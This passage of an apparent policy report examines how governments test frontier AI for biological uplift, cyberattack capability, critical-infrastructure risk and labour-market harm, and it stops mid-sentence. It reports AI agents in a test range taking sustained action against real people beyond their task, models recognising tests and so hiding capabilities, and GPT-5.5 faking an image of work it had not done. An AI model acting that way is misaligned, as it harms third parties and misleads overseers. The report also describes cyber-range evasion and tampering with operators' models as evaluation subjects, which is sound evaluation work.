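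*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks, and gives more weight to errors by the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before any practical work. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and later used a wrong one. Only 29 ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, although the 29 may have been the more careful workers.

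Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This is a good reason not to use the 2025 result as evidence about current models. However, a new trial might not find large uplift, because some participants would still fail at the laboratory work.

Newer trials have compared models with each other. In Anthropic's virology trial, plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model gives novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Since both groups had a model, Reflection could hide which one each person was using. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its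 results were not statistically significant.

Reflection wanted to estimate *marginal risk*, the danger its release would add given that Kimi K3 already exists. That is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to release a model, but if every developer uses the previous model as its baseline, each can report a small increase while the total added risk becomes large. Under the FRONTIER Act, this comparison would not be a defence. A trial for a government should include a group with no model.

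Public laboratory trials have concentrated on novices. For example, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used employees with no laboratory experience. Expert trials are harder because experts are scarce and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research, but they may matter more. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Unlike a trial of novices, evidence from real use can reveal such people, but only the developer can collect it.

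The other difficulty is that trials are slow. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests on each new model are still reliable. If a trial found danger after a release, the company could then tighten its safeguards. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. NIST is also trying to make the method more consistent, and in November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

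### CAISSI's agreements with developers

The US government does much of its testing through CAISSI. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these brought the number of companies with agreements to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre may test models before and after release. The testing takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

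When NIST expanded its CAISI agreements, it said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers could supply models with reduced safeguards, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. An attacker who gets past the refusals, or steals the weights, would get any knowledge they were blocking. The evaluator should also test the finished product separately, since that is what most people can reach.

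The number 40 is a poor measure of the evaluations' quality, because an automated run of a question set and a months-long trial each count as one. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company can withdraw.

The centre's independence has become less certain since then. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre has since published the draft on uplift, which gives guidance on methods but does not assess any company's model.

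### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides whether a model reaches that threshold.

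Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public one. Thirty days is long enough for automated tests and expert red teaming but too short for a trial like the Active Site one. The order also rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models, so a model could cross the threshold and go on sale without any government test.

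The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it. Government testing of that model would depend on the separate agreements with CAISI.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the agencies met the August deadline. The administration has not published the result. In September it reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but it later declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

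### Whether the tests should be secret

A terrorist group could use detailed test results to learn which model is unusually good at a particular step in making a weapon, and what to ask it. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will then overstate what those models can do on new problems. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private for this reason.

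Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Under Order 14409, the NSA has a leading role in setting the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise and access to catch an error. Such access mattered in the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, where outside researchers who could read the transcripts found that almost half of the people recorded as choosing the right materials could not have succeeded with what they actually used. If the trial had been classified, officials might still attribute nearly all those failures to poor manual skill.

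The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. The centres' staff already work with classified material, and the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. The assessment would add time to a process that allows only 30 days of access. The centres also depend on the Defense Department, so they could more easily resist pressure from a company than from the administration.

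Governments could resolve much of the conflict by publishing a test's design and keeping its content secret. Hong and colleagues published their sample sizes, rules for success, statistical methods and main results after an advisory board had considered the risks of doing so. A government could disclose how many people took part, which baseline they used, whether graders were blind and whether the model's safeguards were on, while withholding the questions and the model's answers. None of those facts would help anyone build a weapon, and without them Congress can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a trial that was too small to find anything.

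## Testing for threats to critical infrastructure

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named three ways AI could harm critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals. Attackers could use AI to break into the computers that run a service. They could also attack an AI system that the service's operator relies on. Or that system could fail without an attack, because of mistakes in how people designed or used it. Clause (C) of S. 2938 covers all three because it applies to threats to infrastructure regardless of who is behind them.

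Suppose a water company uses an AI model to recommend how much chlorine to add. A criminal might use a different model to break into the company's network and reach the pumps. An intruder might send the company's model false chlorine readings. Or a sensor might wear out, so that the model recommends the wrong dose without any intruder. Each threat needs its own test, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Evaluators can study the break-in on a simulated network, the false readings by tampering with the model's inputs, and the worn-out sensor by simulating breakdowns and watching how the model and the staff cope.

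### Cyber ranges

A *cyber range* is a controlled network that simulates real systems. AISI says that in its tests, an AI agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Older tests mostly used *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model looks for a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. These are easy to mark, but a pass-or-fail result makes progress hard to measure, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods. A real attack also takes many steps across several machines, and on a range testers can record how far a model gets.

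Most of AISI's published results are from two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it more relevant to infrastructure. Industrial control systems are part of *operational technology* (OT), the computers and equipment that run physical processes such as pumping water, as distinct from the information technology (IT) in an office.

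*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. None of the seven finished The Last Ones or the other range, Cooling Tower. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first completions of Cooling Tower.

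| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February 2026 | Not completed; best run 22 steps | Not completed; averages of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, best run 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs; average 22 steps | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

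Ten runs give only a rough success rate. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones could be chance. The April failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the IT parts of the range. An evaluator could start some runs beyond the office network to test the later steps even if a model can't complete the earlier ones. The May results came from a newer version of the same model, so a government that tests each model only once may miss an improvement of this kind.

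*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) describes results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses the designers did not intend. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* (Antipov, 2026). Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, though that would still be enough for most attackers. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result applies to someone who has bypassed the safeguards, not to an ordinary customer.

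Despite its name, Zero Energy provides only weak evidence about threats to power stations. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulated enterprise network, and a model that can get into a company's network can't necessarily damage its machinery. The completions of Cooling Tower are more direct evidence, but they date from May.

The label "hardened" could cover anything from up-to-date software to a staffed security centre, so anyone who commissions a range test should ask for a list of the defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. That finding and the Zero Energy result can both be right if Irregular's toughest targets had better defences than Zero Energy.

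### How a range can mislead

AISI's first two ranges are easier targets than a well-run network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are looking for it, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. These omissions matter more in a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, a model would get through the seven steps of Cooling Tower unnoticed 70% of the time (0.95^7), but the 32 steps of The Last Ones only 19% of the time (0.95^32).

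How well AI agents avoid detection is still unclear. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered their attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on several open ranges, found that they could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines but still left warning signs. The systems' results also varied widely from run to run. Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% for evasion and GPT-6 Astra at 52%, although only Astra solved Zero Energy, so the newer model was better at breaking in but not much stealthier. Even if an agent sets off an alert, someone has to act on it in time, and the fastest run on Zero Energy was short enough to finish during one night shift.

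Testers can partly address this problem by adding monitoring software to the range and recording how many steps the model completes before the first alert. A more demanding test would add human defenders who can cut off the model's access.

A small token budget has the opposite effect and makes a model look weaker than it is. In AISI's first study of the two ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special skill from the user. The effect also appears on shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of single-skill challenges under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and all six without it.

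Attackers can afford much larger budgets than these. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker can make repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs (1 − 0.7^10). Against a real target, however, early failures might alert the defenders.

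Open-weight models also limit how long a reassuring result stays valid. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August, concluded that a few closed models were no longer the only ones able to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. An infrastructure operator can therefore treat a range result for a closed model as a rough forecast of the hacking ability anyone may be able to download within a year, without safeguards the developer can enforce.

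A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A cyber range with empty mailboxes and no staff at work contains many signs that it is a test.

Testing on a cyber range can itself cause harm. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task, during a 122-run exercise with seven models. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run. A ministry should require at least these controls from a contractor that tests attacks on industrial systems, and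 should keep the range physically separate from any working plant.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Warnings from British and American agencies give some evidence of how attackers use AI outside a test range. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit old flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

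The agency linked the rise to *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security testers originally used it to check their own defences. The most prominent framework is ARTEX, an open-source tool that attackers were abusing within weeks of its release in July. Either its owner or the code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but with little effect. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the removal. Some of these consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

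On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" since at least October. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI counts police forces and government offices as critical infrastructure, so its warning doesn't establish that anyone has used AI to attack a power grid or a waterworks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

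The attackers use familiar methods and still pick the targets and supervise, but software now does most of the other work. This is consistent with both agencies' accounts. The FBI describes a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), while the NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses under attack were "new or novel" and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

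Testers usually calculate uplift as the change in the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so their results can miss harm from an increase in the number of attempts. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month on small water companies and 1% succeed. If AI lets them make 1,000 attempts at the same success rate, successful attacks rise from 1 to 10 a month, but the uplift per attempt is zero. To detect this change, governments need to count attempts and incidents. The FBI gave no incident count with its warning, so operators can't use it to estimate how much their own risk has grown.

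Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. If this works, range tests against last year's typical defences will overstate the threat. But the effort will change little if small utilities lack the staff to fix the flaws the models find.

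### Attacks on an operator's own AI

Operators are also bringing AI into the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage the grid and support its operators in real time. The more staff rely on such a tool, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* describes how machine learning could generate fake sensor readings that cause an industrial system to adjust itself in damaging ways. Machine learning could also falsify data to hide an attack in progress.

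To test for this, evaluators tamper with a model's inputs and measure how much its recommendations change. For the water company, they could shift one chlorine reading a little at a time until the model recommends an unsafe dose, then repeat the test with two or three false readings at once. The company then learns how much of its network an attacker would have to control. If one false reading is enough, the company needs to replace the model or check its recommendations separately. If an attacker would need to falsify readings from four sensors on separate networks, ordinary security may be enough.

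The Department of Energy offers tests of this sort on its Mjölnir AI Testbed, which is meant for utilities, grid operators and their suppliers. Users can observe what an attack does to a model, measure how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and to leaking information, and compare several models under the same conditions. They can learn from the comparison which model is the most robust and by how much, but even the most robust one may be unsafe. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, tests AI-based tools on a cyber range for energy systems and also studies how attackers could use AI against individual devices.

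### Failures without an attacker

Weeks before the FBI's warning, outages disrupted Microsoft platforms and federal agencies in the United States. Officials attributed most of them to technical issues rather than attacks, so tests of a model's hacking ability would not predict failures like these.

The main laboratory method is *fault injection*, in which testers break part of a system to see how the rest responds. They might freeze a sensor at its last value, delay data by ten minutes, cut the link to the model or feed it contradictory readings. They record whether the model detects each fault, how long detection takes, and whether the model hands control to a person or continues giving bad advice. A frozen sensor is often more dangerous than one that sends no data, because its readings still look plausible.

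The number of tests grows quickly when testers combine faults. A plant with 50 possible faults needs 50 tests to cover each one separately, but 1,225 to cover every pair and 19,600 to cover every group of three. Testers therefore run most combinations in software and save the expensive simulator sessions for the few that did the most damage. They can also choose combinations with a common trigger, such as a flood that cuts the power and the data link at the same time.

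Human operators may catch the model's mistakes or make them worse. An inexpensive first test is a *shadow trial*, in which the model receives live data but nobody acts on its advice, so customers face no added risk. Engineers later compare the advice with what the operators did. A disagreement does not prove that the model was wrong, so independent engineers have to judge each important case. A trial in a calm month will also contain few of the emergencies that matter.

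A shadow trial also can't show how staff behave once they trust the model. To test this, testers can have operators work with the model in a simulator for some hours, then switch the model off during a simulated emergency. They can then measure how long the operators take to regain control, compared with a group that never had the model. For example, if the operators take 12 minutes and a tank overflows after eight, the model is unsafe for that job, even if its advice was perfect until it was switched off.

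NIST's profile for infrastructure operators is still in preparation, and the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. In the meantime, a regulator that has to approve a system can require fault injection and a shutdown test before approving it.

### When many operators fail together

A country can usually cope when one water company fails, because neighbouring companies can send tankers and engineers. It is much worse off if half its water companies fail in the same week. The risk of that depends heavily on whether the failures have a common cause.

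Suppose that ten operators each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more occur in the same month is:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k), for k from 5 to 10 ≈ 0.000000024

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators out of ten. The result is about 1 in 40 million, so nobody would plan for it.

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something all ten operators share, such as the same AI model, and that it stops all of them at once. Each operator still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of that risk is now common to all:

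P(all ten fail together) = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000 each month, or about once in 83 years, and roughly 40,000 times as likely as before. Whether any failures share a cause matters more than exactly how many do. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, still about 4,000 times the figure for independent failures. The calculation assumes that the shared fault affects every operator. Operators that installed a faulty update on different days might escape it, which is a good reason to stagger updates.

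Testing one model at one operator can't distinguish these cases, because the failure rate is 1% in both. The average number of failures is also the same, at one operator every ten months. A programme that estimates likelihood "for a given advanced AI system", as S. 2938 requires, could measure that 1% accurately and still miss the danger of a national outage. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, because an attack that works on the model at one company will probably work at the other nine.

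To estimate the risk that one fault disrupts several operators at once, a government first needs a register of which model, version, cloud provider and supplier each operator uses. The risk depends partly on how concentrated the AI market is, but operators can share a model even when there are many alternatives. Operators that buy from different suppliers may also rely on the same underlying model. Once the register exists, evaluators can inject one fault, such as a bad update, into several simulated operators at the same time and count how many fail.

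Testing also has to trace how failures spread from one service to the next, because a water company that uses no AI still stops pumping when its electricity fails. The Department of Energy already uses AI to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Combining such a model with a register of AI suppliers would let officials see which single failure could stop the most services.

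## Testing for harm to labour markets

A model can put people out of work while doing exactly what its developer intended. Testers who examine a water company's AI look for faults and break-ins, but an insurer that replaces its claims clerks with a reliable model has suffered neither. Clause (D) of S. 2938 covers harm to labour markets all the same. To estimate how likely a model is to cause it, an evaluator has to follow a chain of steps from the model to people's jobs:

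| Step | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the model do part of the job? | Exposure scores, tests of real work |
| Adoption | Do employers and staff use it? | Usage data, surveys |
| Time saved | How many fewer hours does each unit of output take? | Trials, time records |
| Demand | Do customers buy more if the price falls? | Price and sales data |
| Employment | Do employers cut posts or hire fewer people? | Payroll and tax records |
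| Adjustment | Do the people affected find comparable work? | Records that follow individuals |

Testing the model provides evidence about ability and a little about time saved, but none about the other steps.

### Exposure scores

Most studies of AI and jobs start from an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from a team mostly at OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took their tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and the model GPT-4 each rated whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The possible ratings were:

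- E0: no;
- E1: yes, with a chatbot alone;
- E2: only with extra software built on the model.

O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and core tasks count double. Eloundou and colleagues then calculate three scores, where E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of tasks with those ratings:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose a claims clerk has four core tasks (two E1, one E2 and one E0) and two supplemental tasks (one E1 and one E2). The task weights add up to 10, with E1 tasks accounting for 5 and E2 tasks for 3, so α is 50%, β is 65% and ζ is 80%.

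The choice of score matters even more for a whole country. By the human ratings, the share of American workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% under α, 19% under β and up to 49% under ζ. The study uses β by default, so its default figure of 19% depends on counting each E2 task as half an exposed task.

A high score also doesn't mean that AI could replace the worker, because the rating doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. If AI halves the time a clerk needs for every task, the clerk is 100% exposed but still has half the work to do. The rating doesn't measure how long each task takes or how much it matters, which is why barbers come out as fairly exposed.

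The scores have also aged. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, criticise policy studies for still using them after three years of progress in AI. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the 2023 rating rules and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, while ratings for purely physical or purely linguistic work were stable.

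An evaluator can reduce this problem by using several scores. Frank and colleagues, as described by Lund and colleagues, found that exposure scores were often only weakly related to one another and that no single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five sets of scores explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Outside the United States, an evaluator also has to match American job descriptions to local ones, and the same job title may cover different work.

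### What people use AI for

Newer measures are based on how people actually use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's Claude models to O\*NET tasks. It also labels use as "automative", where AI substitutes for a person's work, or "augmentative", where it complements that work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use these labels in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) to test whether employment falls mainly where people hand tasks over to AI.

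This distinction improves on exposure scores, but the index covers only one company's customers, and Claude itself assigns the labels. Automating a task also may not eliminate a job, since a clerk who has an AI draft every letter may stay employed and send more letters.

Surveys can cover people who use other products or none. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use and supplied both a chatbot and training, the figures were 93% and 28%. Any of these four numbers could be called an "adoption rate", so a study that reports an adoption rate should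 specify how often people use the product.

### Tests of real work

Exposure scores record opinions about what a model could do. Two benchmarks from October 2025 instead test models on real pieces of work and compare the results with a professional's. In the first results, the best score was 47.6% on one benchmark and 2.5% on the other.

The higher score was on OpenAI's GDPval, for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The lower score was on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought finished projects from freelancers for the RLI, together with the client's brief and files.

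| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations; main results use 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, architecture, audio, data analysis |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Three trained evaluators, who compare the AI's work with the professional's as a reference |
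| Pass rule | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The pass rules are too similar to explain much of this gap. The models were also similar. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests, and each scored below 2% on the RLI. RLI projects take people longer, but a later analysis by the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones.

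The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval is mostly writing, analysis and office documents, which current models handle well. The RLI has a lot of design and media work, and excludes some software work because graders could not easily check it on their web platform. Early agents often produced childlike drawings, videos that stopped too soon or houses whose design changed between views. GDPval's instructions also contain all the context the model needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

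Grading may have widened the gap slightly. RLI evaluators know which version is the professional's, which could make them harsher on the AI's. GDPval graders see unlabelled work, although they could sometimes guess its origin because Grok occasionally named itself.

Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI could do. GDPval and the RLI both leave out physical work. GDPval also leaves out conversations with other people and tasks that need a company's own software or a lot of unwritten know-how. The RLI leaves out anything that requires dealing with a client, such as tutoring or customer service, so an official would learn little from it about call-centre jobs.

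### The latest scores

Scores on both benchmarks have risen. The best model on GDPval has since reached roughly 74%. For the RLI, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 38 of the 240 projects. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

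An evaluator can't attribute the whole rise to the models, because some of it comes from changes in how they were tested. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The three newer models could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The new setup is still a fair way to estimate what an employer could achieve today.

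The leaderboard stops at Fable 5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models. GDPval scores for the newest models are also hard to find. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead gives results for other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place, but it uses Elo ratings, which score models relative to one another. These ratings can help a buyer choose between models, but a labour ministry can't use them to find out how often any of the models matches a professional.

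Human grading is the main reason for these gaps. For each model, GDPval's published results required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. That adds up to about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

Automated grading would be much cheaper, but so far it is not accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models' RLI results. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times what human graders gave it, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than twice what they gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a government could use one to choose which models humans should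 evaluate.

### From a pass rate to hours saved

An employer can't simply use the work that passes and discard the rest, because someone has to check which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. With a single attempt by the model, the expert's time is:

expected time = review time + (1 − pass rate) × time to do the task alone

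Suppose a task takes seven hours and a review takes one. With a pass rate of 74%, the expert spends 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours on average and saves 60% of the time. With a pass rate of 2.5%, the average is 7.8 hours, so the model makes the work slower. The model saves time only when the pass rate exceeds one in seven, or about 14%.

A model can therefore go from useless to worthwhile with a fairly small improvement, and adoption may jump at that point. Evaluators can look for this point by measuring review time as well as quality. They should also measure how often reviewers miss serious mistakes, since an employer who skips careful checking will save more hours but may lose customers.

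### Why one test result can fit opposite outcomes

Even an accurate estimate of time saved does not reveal what will happen to employment. Suppose that a model can do 60% of the hours in a particular kind of work, that firms with 30% of the market adopt it, and that it halves the time those hours take. Across the industry, the work needed for each unit of output falls by:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%

If labour makes up 60% of costs and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 0.6 × 9% = 5.4%. What happens next depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For small changes in price:

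change in employment = (1 − 0.09) × (1 + elasticity × 0.054) − 1

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −9% |
| 0.5 | +2.7% | −6.5% |
| 1 | +5.4% | −4.1% |
| 2 | +10.8% | +0.8% |

The model and its test scores are the same in every row. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 1.8. Cheaper processing is unlikely to lead people to make many more insurance claims, so claims clerks may be near the top of the table. Cheaper software might attract many new buyers, which would put programmers nearer the bottom.

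Demand won't rise to offset job losses if firms keep the savings instead of lowering prices. If they passed on only half, the price would fall by 2.7%, and employment would drop by 4.1% even with an elasticity of 2. The calculation also ignores the cost of the AI and assumes that wages and hours per worker stay the same. An evaluator can estimate the elasticity from how sales responded to earlier price changes, but an estimate based on small changes may not hold if AI halves the price.

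The industry average also doesn't show the large differences between firms. Firms that adopt the model need 30% fewer hours per unit and can cut their prices by 18%. If they win customers from their rivals, they may keep all their staff while firms that never bought the model lose jobs.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies profit when people use AI for work, and growth in AI projects does not show that freelancers have more work overall.

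### What American payroll records show

The most recent large study of employment in the United States uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using the β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

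They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would now stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

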